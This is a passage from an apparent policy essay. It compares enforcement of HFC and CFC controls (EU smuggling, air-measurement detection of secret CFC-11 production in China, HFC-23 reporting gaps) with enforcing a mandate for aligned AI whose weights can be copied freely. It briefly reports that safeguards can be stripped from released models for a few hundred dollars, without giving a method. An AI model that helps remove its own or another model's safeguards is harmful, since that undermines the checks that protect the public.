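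EIA points to a mismatch in trade records as part of its evidence. For 2018, China reported exporting 120,751 tonnes of HFCs to the EU, while the EU recorded 54,955 tonnes from China. But the customs codes used for these totals include some other chemicals, and a Chinese exporter may not know where a cargo will end up. Using a different set of Chinese data, the Commission found no gap in 2017 but did find one in 2016, when prices had hardly risen and smuggling would have earned little. The Turkish records are more persuasive because the gap grew steadily as the quotas tightened. In 2020, Turkey reported sending 276 tonnes to Romania, and Romania recorded receiving nine.

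The most independent check comes from the government of the German state of Hessen, which surveyed car repair shops in 2019 and estimated that about 25% of the HFC-134a they used was illegal. That is close to the top of EIA's range, though it covers only one gas in one trade and one region. Among respondents, 68% did not know whether their gas was covered by quota.

An evasion rate of around 20% is therefore plausible but unproven. Even with that much evasion, the limits have had a large effect. Prices for legal HFCs stayed high. They would have collapsed, as CFC prices did in 1994, if smugglers had been able to bring in as much as buyers wanted. By 2022 the EU's official consumption of HFCs was 45% of what the Kigali Amendment allowed. Increasing that consumption by 30% to account for smuggled gas would bring it to about 59%.

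### The 2024 rules

The EU rewrote its law in February 2024. Supply now falls faster and reaches zero in 2050, and several of the changes answer particular tricks:

- **Quota checks.** Customs computers should show in real time whether an importer has enough quota left. Governments had to connect their systems from March 2025, but EIA found in February 2026 that Belgium might be the only one to have done so.
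- **Transit.** Smugglers had declared that gas was only crossing the EU and then sold it inside. In July 2020 Dutch officials seized 14 tonnes that had entered at Hamburg, supposedly for Lithuania, when the real buyer was in Poland. Transit cargoes must now pass through designated customs offices with trained staff.
- **Cylinders.** Disposable cylinders have been illegal to sell in the EU since 2007, so traders switched to refillable ones that nobody intended to refill. Importers must now show that they have arrangements to take the cylinders back, all the way from the final user.
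- **Fines.** The maximum fine in each country must be at least five times the value of the gas, and eight times for a repeat offence within five years. A firm that exceeds its quota loses twice the excess from its next allocation.

These are maximum fines, and courts can impose much less. In an EIA survey of EU governments covering 2019 and 2020, only four reported any penalties, which ranged from €488 to about €133,000. The largest was for a company in Hungary that had tried to sell 423 disposable cylinders of HFC-134a. It works out at €314 a cylinder, two to three times what a Romanian dealer was asking for one in 2020.

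The law also tries to reduce demand. It bans HFCs from more kinds of new equipment, and since January 2025 it has banned refilling refrigeration systems with new gas whose warming effect is at least 2,500 times that of carbon dioxide, which rules out R404A. Reclaimed gas is allowed until 2030. EIA considers such bans more important than policing, and the history of CFC-12 supports this because the American black market never recovered once the old cars had gone. But supermarket refrigeration systems last 10 to 20 years, and by 2024 only 30% of the EU's large central systems had switched to natural refrigerants such as carbon dioxide and ammonia. In 2027 the annual quota will drop from about 43 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to 22 million, and the price gap will widen again unless demand falls just as quickly.

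### Undercover in Italy

EIA investigators posed as buyers in Italy in 2025 and found that many dealers had stopped offering R404A because of the ban on refilling equipment with high-warming gases. Others still sold it under a different name.

A man representing an Albanian supplier offered R404A as reclaimed gas. EIA suspects the gas was new, because Albania has little capacity to reclaim refrigerants. The supplier's apparent distributor in Italy denied knowingly selling new gas as reclaimed and provided import papers. At another company, a junior employee offered 200 kilograms of new R404A but said he would have to list a different material on the invoice. A senior colleague later withdrew the offer.

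A third firm's representative said that its parent company had quota for about 3,200 cylinders a year, while the firm sold 6,000 to 7,000. He called the quota "impossible to control". Both companies rejected EIA's account.

These conversations show how people evade the rules, but not how many do. EIA picked Italy because it was a known centre of the trade, and a salesman trying to impress a large customer may exaggerate. The third firm's representative said that €200,000 spent on cylinders would bring in almost €500,000, and that selling 100 cylinders a month earned about €3,000. These figures are consistent only if a cylinder costs around €20, or if the first applies to an importer and the second to a small reseller.

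Laboratory tests are firmer evidence. Prozon, a Polish environmental group, tested gas from a supplier who was offering a tonne of R449A at a suspiciously low price. The gas was R404A, which has nearly three times the warming effect. Gray's *HVAC Industry Warns of Counterfeit Refrigerants Entering U.S. Supply Chain* describes a related problem that American distributors have with cylinders that imitate trusted brands but hold illegal gas.

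Even an honest buyer would struggle to avoid illegal gas, because EU law requires proof of quota only when gas first enters the market. Once a cylinder has passed through Bulgaria or Romania, a dealer in Naples can sell it without showing that anyone had quota for it. Police and environmental inspectors who find it in a warehouse have trouble proving that it is illegal. Germany closed this gap in its own market in 2021 by requiring every seller in the chain to document the quota. The 2024 law allows the Commission to introduce tracing across the EU, but by April 2026 it had not done so.

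A mandate for aligned AI could have the same weakness. If officials certified systems only at the first sale, the freight company could show an invoice for a certified model, but an inspector would still need a way to check that the certified model was the one running on the company's computers.

Online markets make late checks even more important. EIA collected 50 advertisements for HFCs on Facebook Marketplace in Poland between July 2025 and January 2026. None gave all the seller information that EU law requires, and 18 offered disposable cylinders. In November 2026, reporters found sellers on Alibaba, Facebook Marketplace and Made-in-China willing to ship HFCs to Europe without asking for the necessary documents, according to Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*. Older gases are still for sale too. In *Cold play*, Ngwenya (2026) describes buying a cylinder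 of R22, an HCFC, for cash from an unregistered dealer in Durban, South Africa.

### What seizures measure

Customs inspections are the main way that governments discover illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of the workshop on strengthening the effective implementation and enforcement* (2023). It would be natural to judge the size of the trade by how much they find, but the amount seized depends on two things:

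amount seized = amount smuggled × share that officials catch

Seizures can rise even when smuggling falls. If smugglers bring in 5,000 tonnes and officials catch 5%, they seize 250 tonnes. If smuggling then falls to 4,000 tonnes and officials catch 10%, they seize 400 tonnes.

EIA's database of reported seizures in Europe shows 545 tonnes in 2020, then a fall, then a rise from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to 670 in 2024. EIA says the fall could reflect less smuggling, less policing or better concealment. Awards for customs officers and a call for more reporting may also have inflated the earlier figures. EIA is equally cautious about the later rise.

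Official seizure figures raise the same difficulty. Italian authorities reported seizing nearly 500 tonnes in 2024, which would be about three quarters of EIA's total for all of Europe. Italy may have the largest black market or the most active police. The World Customs Organization coordinates a yearly international operation against environmental crime. It reported seizures of a record 345 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting substances in 2024 and 168 tonnes in 2025. Italy's 2024 figure is higher than the worldwide one because the operation covers only part of each year's enforcement work. EIA compiles its database from government reports, news stories and a survey of customs services, so the official figures are not an independent check on it.

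Seizures can still give a rough idea of the smuggler's risk. The 545 tonnes seized in 2020 were equivalent to 1.7 million tonnes of CO2. If EIA is right that smugglers were bringing in the equivalent of 20 to 30 million tonnes, officials caught about 6–9%, close to the share of CFCs that American officials caught in the 1990s. Spanish police seem to have done slightly better in one case in 2021. They seized 27 tonnes and found papers for another 180 tonnes that the network had already imported, so they recovered 13% of the known total.

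The break-even formula for CFC smugglers implies that a fine of five times the market value would make smuggling unprofitable once officials caught one shipment in six (17%), however cheaply the smuggler had bought the gas. This assumes courts always impose the full fine. If officials caught only 6–9% of shipments, even the EU's new maximum fine would not be enough, unless investigators could also punish people for gas already sold.

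Financial investigators can help uncover illegal refrigerant. In October 2025, the Spanish tax agency's work led to the seizure of 53 tonnes of refrigerant and nearly €1 million in cash. Investigators can still examine tax records after the gas is gone, as with the false export papers in Miami.

Seizures continued in 2026. Italian authorities took 24 tonnes in February. In August, Greek customs officers found 1,296 cylinders in two cases at the Turkish and North Macedonian borders (Katsaros, 2026, *ΑΑΔΕ*). If the cylinders were the usual size, they held 16 to 18 tonnes in total. The importers would have avoided more than €338,000 in duties.

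US prosecutors have started to bring HFC cases too. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged a San Diego man with smuggling refrigerants from Mexico, hidden under a tarpaulin and tools in his vehicle. It was the first prosecution to include charges under the 2020 law that phases down HFCs.

### No agreement in Kigali

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have discussed for several years how to strengthen these controls. At an informal meeting in November 2025, participants repeatedly praised iPIC, but a suggestion to make it a formal part of the treaty met strong resistance. Governments are not required to report the illegal shipments they find, and most do not.

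The parties to the Montreal Protocol took up the question again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, with proposals on licensing, data reporting, information exchange and illegal trade. They agreed on US$695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, which will help developing countries carry out their phase-downs. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they reached no decision on illegal trade, not even on extra tools for countries to use voluntarily. They will return to the subject in 2027. Most developing countries have to make their first cuts in HFCs in 2029.

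## How did air measurements expose secret CFC-11 production?

In the 2010s, factories in eastern China secretly made thousands of tonnes of CFC-11, and Chinese manufacturers used at least some of it to make insulating foam. Neither iPIC nor port inspections would have revealed gas that stayed in the country, because it needed no export licence and never crossed a border. Official production figures didn't show it either, since governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production anywhere since 2006. Scientists found out because CFC-11 leaks into air that they can sample from far away, whereas a company that runs an unsafe AI model releases nothing comparable.

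CFC-11 is chemically similar to the CFC-12 in old car air conditioners. Industry used it mainly to make the foam in building insulation and refrigerators, and this foam leaks it for decades. Some CFC-11 would still have been escaping in the 2010s even if everyone had obeyed the ban, so scientists had to work out whether more was escaping than the old foam would release.

### From concentration to emissions

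Two networks have measured CFCs in the air for more than 40 years, one run by NOAA and the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), by an international group of universities and institutes. Ron Prinn, who leads AGAGE, explains in the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* that the early stations were deliberately put in remote places. By the time air reaches them, the wind has mixed the emissions of many countries, so a few stations can represent the whole lower atmosphere. Scientists average the readings and convert them into the total weight of CFC-11 in the air.

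They can then estimate emissions with what they call a one-box model, which treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed container. Gas enters when somebody emits it and disappears when sunlight breaks it up high in the stratosphere. The lifetime is the average time a molecule survives. The balance is:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount in the air ÷ lifetime

Suppose the air holds 5,500 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 and the gas has a lifetime of 54.5 years, which are realistic approximate values for the mid-2010s. Sunlight then destroys 5,500 ÷ 54.5, or about 101 thousand tonnes a year. Without emissions, the amount in the air would fall by that much each year. If it falls by only 33 thousand tonnes, emissions must have added the other 68 thousand. The Associated Press (2018) gives the natural loss as 2% a year, close to the 1.8% in this example.

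The answer depends heavily on CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime, which nobody can measure directly. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) compares several estimates. Scientific assessments in the early 2000s used 45 years, and a later review recommended 52 years. A set of computer models gave an average of 62 years over a longer period, while Lickley and colleagues estimated 49.1 years for 2010. The table applies these lifetimes to the same 5,500 thousand tonnes and the same yearly fall of 33 thousand tonnes.

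| Assumed lifetime | Destroyed each year (thousand tonnes) | Emissions each year (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 122 | 89 |
| 49.1 years | 112 | 79 |
| 52 years | 106 | 73 |
| 54.5 years | 101 | 68 |
| 62 years | 89 | 56 |

The estimates differ by as much as 33 thousand tonnes, far more than the secret emissions turned out to be. But an error in CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime shifts every year's estimate by nearly the same amount, so it has little effect on the trend. Scientists could therefore be fairly confident that emissions had risen even if they were unsure of the total. A rise would be suspicious whatever the total, because leaks from old foam should shrink each year as people demolish buildings and scrap refrigerators.

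### The slowdown after 2012

The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell only about half as fast. Stephen Montzka of NOAA presented the slowdown at two scientific meetings in 2016, asking in his titles whether it came from "bumps in the road to ozone recovery" or from variations in how the atmosphere moves and destroys the gas.

There was good reason to hesitate before attributing the slower decline to new emissions, because a change in the winds could also have caused it. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 only once the gas reaches the upper stratosphere, and Lickley and colleagues estimate that the round trip takes roughly three to seven years. If the winds carried less of the gas upwards for a while, less of it would break up and the decline would slow without any increase in emissions. In the one-box example, an increase in the gas's lifetime from 54.5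 to about 62.5 years would slow the decline by the same amount as 13 thousand tonnes of new emissions a year.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to estimate that annual emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes (25 ± 13%) since 2012. They then ran three-dimensional models to see how much changes in the stratosphere could explain the slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11. The results confirmed that emissions had risen, but suggested that the rise might be up to 50% smaller, or as little as about 6.5 thousand tonnes.

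Other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, as it would if someone in the north had started emitting more. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial chemicals. Polluted air arriving from an industrial region could cause that pattern, while changes in the stratosphere were very unlikely to. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 again without reporting it, and they suspected eastern Asia. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who had not worked on the study, called it "rogue production".

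An extra 13 thousand tonnes a year is not much less than the usual estimate of 20 thousand tonnes for the worldwide CFC black market of the mid-1990s. But the black market estimate is for gas sold, while the 13 thousand tonnes is gas that reached the air, and foam makers may have produced much more than they released.

### Tracing the plumes

It is hard to locate a source from remote stations because the air that reaches them is already mixed, so in recent decades scientists have put some stations closer to industry. One is Gosan, an AGAGE station on the South Korean island of Jeju. Another, run by a Japanese institute, is on Hateruma, a small island near Taiwan. When the wind blows from an industrial area, gas concentrations at these stations jump, then return to the background level. Sunyoung Park, who runs the Gosan station, noticed that the jumps in CFC-11 had grown after 2012.

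To find out where the gas came from, scientists use a computer model and weather records to trace the air's path back from the station. For each air sample, the model calculates which areas the air crossed and how strongly emissions from each area would affect the reading. A single sample could have picked up its CFC-11 in several places, but comparing samples that arrived on different winds narrows down the possibilities.

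Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two regions, A and B, could be emitting CFC-11. With Monday's wind, every thousand tonnes a year from A adds 3 parts per trillion to the station's reading, and every thousand from B adds 1. The station measures 32 parts per trillion above the background. By Thursday the wind has shifted, so every thousand tonnes a year from A adds 1 part per trillion and every thousand from B adds 2. The station now measures 14 parts per trillion above the background.

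Monday: 3A + B = 32

Thursday: A + 2B = 14

Only one pair of values fits both days: A emits 10 thousand tonnes a year and B emits 2 thousand.

The real calculation uses years of samples and a map divided into many squares. The measurements cannot determine the emissions from every square, so scientists start with a guess, and a computer adjusts it until the predicted jumps in CFC-11 match those the stations recorded. The answer could therefore reflect the initial guess. In a later analysis of the same region, scientists tried two starting guesses, one with emissions spread evenly over the land and one with emissions spread according to population, and the results agreed.

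Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied the method to data from both stations. Four groups, at the University of Bristol, the UK Met Office, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Swiss laboratory Empa, ran the models. They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The ±3.0 margin is one standard deviation, so the increase is more than two standard deviations above zero.

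The increase in emissions from eastern China accounts for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in Japan, on the Korean peninsula or anywhere else their stations could detect emissions, but most of the world was out of range. The rest could have come from other parts of China, other countries or both.

The researchers were also lucky with where the factories were. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team write that they could not have traced the emissions if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

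### Old foam or new gas?

Rigby and colleagues estimated how much CFC-11 the old foam in buildings and refrigerators could contain, and found far too little to explain the rise in emissions. Without this estimate, a government accused on the basis of air measurements could say that the CFC-11 was made before the ban and escaped when old buildings were demolished, which the treaty allows.

Global emissions are harder to divide between old gas and new. If the world's old foam and equipment (the "bank") held 1 million tonnes of CFC-11, raising the assumed leak rate from 3% to 4% a year would add 10,000 tonnes a year to estimated lawful emissions, or most of the rise that Montzka and colleagues reported. Lickley and colleagues tried to reduce this uncertainty by estimating the bank's size, its leak rate and CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime together. They concluded that 23,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a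 year in 2014–2016 came from somewhere other than the bank.

That is nearly double the 13 thousand tonnes in the earlier study, but the two estimates are compatible because they cover different emissions. Montzka and colleagues measured only the increase since 2012, while Lickley and colleagues counted all emissions beyond those expected from the bank, including any unreported emissions before 2012. Lickley and colleagues also found unexplained emissions of 18.3 thousand tonnes a year of CFC-12 and 7.8 thousand of CFC-113, a related solvent. Their results depend strongly on the assumption that if one gas has a shorter lifetime than modeled, the other two do as well. This is reasonable, since the same winds and sunlight affect how quickly all three gases break down, but it makes their totals less certain than the eastern China result.

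Emissions of two other gases also suggested new production. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process can also yield CFC-12. Scientists found that eastern China's emissions of both carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 had been higher than expected after 2013. The extra carbon tetrachloride could be explained by a working CFC plant but not by old foam.

### What investigators and inspectors added

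The air measurements identified a region but could not show which companies were responsible or what they were using the gas for. Undercover investigators supplied some of those details within weeks of the first scientific paper. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), EIA bought chemical samples online in China, had them tested, and found CFC-11 in ready-mixed ingredients for rigid polyurethane foam. EIA accused 18 companies of selling or using it on a large scale, and New York Times reporters also found evidence that Chinese firms were still using it.

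EIA also suggested a motive. China had tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the gas that foam makers had adopted in place of CFC-11. HCFC prices rose, and some manufacturers quietly went back to CFC-11. If this is right, restricting HCFC-141b made a worse gas attractive again. The industry consisted largely of small and medium-sized firms, which made the change harder to spot.

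EIA estimated from its investigation that China emitted an average of 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. That falls within the first scientific paper's range of 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes, but EIA had already seen the paper, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. EIA's figure is well above the 7,000 tonnes that Rigby and colleagues later found for eastern China, though within two standard deviations of their estimate.

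The Chinese government initially rejected the accusations. EIA had sent it the names of companies in June and early July 2018. At a treaty meeting in July, Chinese officials said they had followed up on 19 firms. They had found no evidence against nine, were awaiting test results for one, and were still investigating the other nine. The delegation accused EIA of making "baseless accusations" and gathering evidence illegally. It was much more respectful of the atmospheric scientists, although it suggested that they could inform the country concerned before publishing.

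Early warning would have let inspectors start sooner. It would also have given a reluctant government time to protect its producers and, if word got out, given the producers time to hide what they were doing. Quick action followed publication. Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies across China, found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. By November the government was calling its own monitoring system "extremely weak". In the summer of 2019 it sent inspectors out again with portable detectors. Over the two campaigns they tested products from more than 1,000 foam makers and firms that mix foam ingredients.

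The 29.9 tonnes that inspectors found equal about 0.4% of a single year's extra emissions from eastern China. The inspectors arrived after months of publicity, which gave producers time to empty their tanks, and the total would not have included gas already inside foam. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much the factories had made, but it shows how badly a government could underestimate secret production if it relied on inspections.

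### How long it took

Scientists repeated the regional analysis with measurements up to 2019. Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had dropped to 5.0 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes that year. This was 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes below the 2014–2017 level and slightly below the 2008–2012 level of 7.2 ± 1.5 thousand tonnes. Global emissions also fell, soon enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

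| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | CFC-11 emissions begin to rise |
| 2016 | Montzka presents the slowdown at scientific meetings |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues publish the global increase |
| July 2018 | EIA accuses 18 Chinese companies |
| August–October 2018 | China inspects 1,172 companies |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace much of the increase to eastern China |
| 2019 | Eastern China's emissions are back to their earlier level |
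| February 2021 | Scientists publish the evidence of the decline |

It therefore took about five years for anyone outside the trade to report the emissions publicly, another year to show where most of them came from, and nearly two more to confirm that they had stopped. At the rate Montzka and colleagues estimated, the extra emissions over the first five years would have totalled about 65,000 tonnes, or half that if changes in the stratosphere caused as much of the slowdown in atmospheric CFC-11's decline as they might have.

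The foam will release more CFC-11. Scientists estimated that the amount held in foam and equipment in eastern China was up to 112 thousand tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013, probably because of the new production. At the top of that range, the increase would be about three times the 35 thousand tonnes that had already escaped from the region (7 thousand tonnes a year for five years). The people who live and work in buildings containing the foam have broken no law, and governments have no practical way to recall the foam.

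The Chinese inspections probably caused only part of the sharp fall in emissions that Yang attributes to them. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 in eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that the factories cut production during 2017 and 2018. The first scientific paper came out in May 2018 and EIA contacted the government that June, so some producers may have stopped before the scandal. The later inspections could still have closed the remaining sites and discouraged others from opening.

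### HFC-23, a gap that remains

Scientists have known for years that the air contains far more of another gas, HFC-23, than officially reported emissions can explain, but they still cannot say why. HFC-23 is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol controls. It is mostly an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22, which factories may still produce as a raw material for plastics such as non-stick coatings. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to control HFC-23 emissions, generally by destroying the gas, and a plant that vents it avoids that cost.

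The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) set the reported emissions against the air measurements in September 2026. According to TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), the figures for 2024 were:

| | Tonnes of HFC-23 |
|---|---|
| Created at HCFC and HFC plants, before any destruction | 23,809 |
| Emissions that countries reported from these plants | 1,003 |
| Estimated emissions from other known sources | 500–2,500 |
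| Total of reported and other known emissions | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emissions according to air measurements | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

More than 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions are missing from the official reports. If countries are right about how much HFC-23 their plants create, and if the missing emissions come from those plants, roughly half of the HFC-23 they create escapes, compared with the about 4% implied by the reports.

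The Scientific Assessment Panel had found gaps of similar size for the two previous years: 10.5 to 12.5 thousand tonnes in 2022 and 11.4 to 12.8 thousand in 2023. Uncertainty in the air measurements is much too small to explain them. Some HFC-23 forms in the air when other gases break down, but that adds less than about 200 tonnes a year. TEAP reviewed every industrial source it knew of and found that they could not explain the gap, even combined. It raised the possibility that countries are not reporting all their emissions.

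China reported 938 tonnes of emissions from 23 facilities in 2024, or 93% of the world total, while the United States reported 57 tonnes from ten and India reported none. TEAP's chemical experts could not fully explain why average emissions per plant vary so much, and they could not be confident that countries use the same methods. These figures don't prove that China is the main source of the missing gas, since a country that reports large emissions may simply be more honest than one that reports zero.

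HFC-23 is a harder case than CFC-11 because legal factories emit it. After 2010, any newly made CFC-11 was suspect unless the treaty specifically allowed it, so an increase in emissions was itself evidence of wrongdoing. An HCFC-22 plant can create HFC-23 lawfully, so an investigator has to show that the owner released more than he reported. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments encouraged one another to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis.

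### Where nobody is measuring

More stations would help scientists find the source of such emissions. According to Park, AGAGE can currently monitor emissions in detail from eastern China, western Japan and the Korean peninsula, along with parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia. Gas released elsewhere still adds to the global total, so secret producers in an unmonitored region could not hide a large release indefinitely, but scientists might be unable to locate it.

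Scientists advising the treaty have proposed ten locations to fill the largest gaps. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) divides them into two groups:

| Priority | Proposed locations |
|---|---|
| Higher | India or Bangladesh, Viet Nam, Botswana or South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or Argentina |
| Not yet prioritised | Algeria, Mexico, Ecuador, Russia, Nigeria |

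Each station could sample emissions from roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometres away. The area covered would change with the seasonal winds, so scientists would need several years of measurements to cover a region properly. They would begin by filling flasks with air twice a week for about six months and sending them to a laboratory. If the site proved suitable, they would take samples more often, and could install instruments for frequent automatic measurements after six to 24 months. Georgetown University is already involved in flask sampling at seven sites, which may help in choosing where to put stations.

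Initial funding is available. In June 2026 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects and another $1.8 million to keep three other planned stations running, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The $9.25 million provides about $3 million per project, including preparation and training, and equals little more than 1% of the Fund's $695 million package for 2027 to 2029.

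Permission for a station is harder to get than money. Each station must be on some government's territory, and its measurements could embarrass that government or its neighbours. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* makes participation voluntary. By July 2026, scientists had held informal talks with five countries. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had said they were interested in continuing, but India and Saudi Arabia had not. A country that accepts money from the Fund must make the data openly available and return the equipment if it stops doing so. This protects the Fund's money, but it would not stop a government from closing a station when the results became embarrassing.

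The parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed the new stations again in Kigali in November 2026, including who would govern them, who would pay, how countries would share the data and who would be liable. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties could not agree on issues such as arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. Under the Fund's June decision, proposals to prepare the three pilot projects are due at its committee's 102nd meeting, and a report on how the projects have gone is due at the 107th. If the committee keeps meeting twice a year, those meetings will be in mid-2028 and late 2030.

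## What changes when the banned product is a file anyone can copy?

A mandate for aligned AI would be harder to enforce than the limits on refrigerants, mainly because someone who shares a model's weights still has them afterwards, while a dealer who sells a cylinder of CFC-12 has to find another before he can make the next sale. A few of the other differences between the two products help the enforcer.

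| Property | Cylinder of refrigerant | Model weights | Enforcing a rule on weights is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Just under $2 a pound for Indian or Mexican CFC-12 in 1997 | Almost nothing | Harder |
| Need for a factory | A chemical plant for every new tonne | A data centre to train the model once, and none to copy it | Easier before release, harder after it |
| Crossing borders | By ship, lorry or bus, past customs officers | Over the internet or on a portable drive | Harder |
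| Being used up | Gas leaks, and owners must buy more | Weights never run out | Harder |
| Recall after release | Officials can seize cylinders, but not gas already in foam | Nobody can find every copy | Harder |
| Dependence on other goods | An air conditioner or foam plant that takes the gas | Chips, electricity and skilled people | Easier for the largest models, less so for small ones |

Production is a good point at which to control both CFCs and AI models, but the opportunity lasts longer for CFCs. The Chinese plants that secretly made CFC-11 had to keep running to supply their customers, which gave scientists years of emissions to measure. A developer has to train a model only once, and after that anyone with the file can copy it. Until training is finished, officials need to watch only a few places. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States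 has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%.

The low cost of copying also makes smuggling harder to deter. Suppose the contractor in the freight company example charges £4,000 a month and, if caught, loses that payment and owes a £4,000 penalty. If copying the file is its only cost, the break-even formula for CFC smugglers gives 4,000 ÷ 8,000, so officials would have to catch the contractor half the time to wipe out its profit. If it also spends £3,000 a month on chips, electricity and staff, they would have to catch it only 12.5% of the time (1,000 ÷ 8,000). A government can't make copying expensive, but it may be able to raise the cost of running the model. The formula doesn't apply to people who give weights away, because they have no profit to lose.

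The larger the model, the more the need for chips and skill protects the public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint document from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They argue that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models need much less. Gomes points out that people can already run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing. Gomes also cites hardware costs falling by about 30% a year. If that continued, a machine that costs £100,000 today would cost about £17,000 in five years, and small firms could afford to run models that only large ones can run now.

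### Why one release can supply the world

Suppose everyone who has a copy of a model passes it to one other person each week. One copy becomes two, then four, and after 20 weeks there are more than a million. If police then destroyed 99.9% of them, about 1,000 would be left, and ten more weeks of sharing would bring the total back to a million. Destroying 99.9% of smuggled CFC-12 would have ended the trade until somebody made or imported more, because the gas cannot be copied. People do not share files this regularly, but seizures would still do little because the remaining copies could easily replace the deleted ones.

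Using a model doesn't reduce the supply either, because answering questions leaves its weights unchanged. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can recall them afterward.

The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. If a company finds that its closed model gives dangerous advice, it can fix the model for every customer at once. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. It can't see who still uses the old version or what they use it for.

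The model that spreads may also differ from the one that somebody tested. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that people modify released models, merge them with others and publish the results. A model that passed its safety tests can therefore have modified versions that would have failed them. According to Toh and Jain, removing safeguards costs a few hundred dollars, and a substantial share of the millions of models in public repositories are adapted from relatively few originals.

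### Why old copies lose their appeal

The quality of an illegal copy stays fixed, while lawful models improve. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. If the freight company could buy a certified system that made far fewer booking errors than a two-year-old illegal one, it would have less reason to break the law. Better lawful models could then shrink the illegal market, as the scrapping of old cars shrank the market for CFC-12.

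The same download figures show that this effect is limited. The other five models were older, so many people were content without the newest one. Booking lorries, for example, may not require the latest model. The effect also depends on new unsafe models no longer appearing. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, puts open models only a few months behind the best closed ones. If developers somewhere kept publishing at that pace, an evader could download the next release.

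A model also doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. If a copy can help somebody make a pathogen today, it will still be able to in ten years, and the pathogen will be just as harmful unless defences have improved. Ageing may therefore reduce the evasion rate more than it reduces the worst harm.

### The LLaMA leak

In 2023, Meta learned how hard it is to recall a model's weights. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers approved case by case. A week later, somebody posted a link on the anonymous forum 4chan to a torrent, which let people download pieces of the file from one another instead of from a central server. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that somebody proposed adding it to Meta's own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

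Meta tried to use copyright law to remove the copies. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to take down repositories that contained the model, and Hugging Face did so. Two weeks later Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a repository called llama-dl. Meta's agent had checked a sample of other users' copies of the repository and believed that all or most of them also infringed copyright. GitHub removed the whole network of 403 repositories. But llama-dl held only a short program that downloaded LLaMA from another site, so the takedown did not remove the weights themselves.

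In a June 2023 letter to Meta (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained of LLaMA's "unrestrained availability". They noted that LLaMA would write a message asking for money while posing as the recipient's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also accepted that open models can help outside experts find and fix weaknesses.

Meta probably did more to reduce the leaked model's appeal by releasing a better one, Llama 2, in July 2023. Most businesses could lawfully download and use it, so they had little reason to risk running the leaked version. A government that mandates safe systems could hope for the same result only if buyers found the lawful system as attractive as the illegal one.

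### What pirated films suggest about blocking

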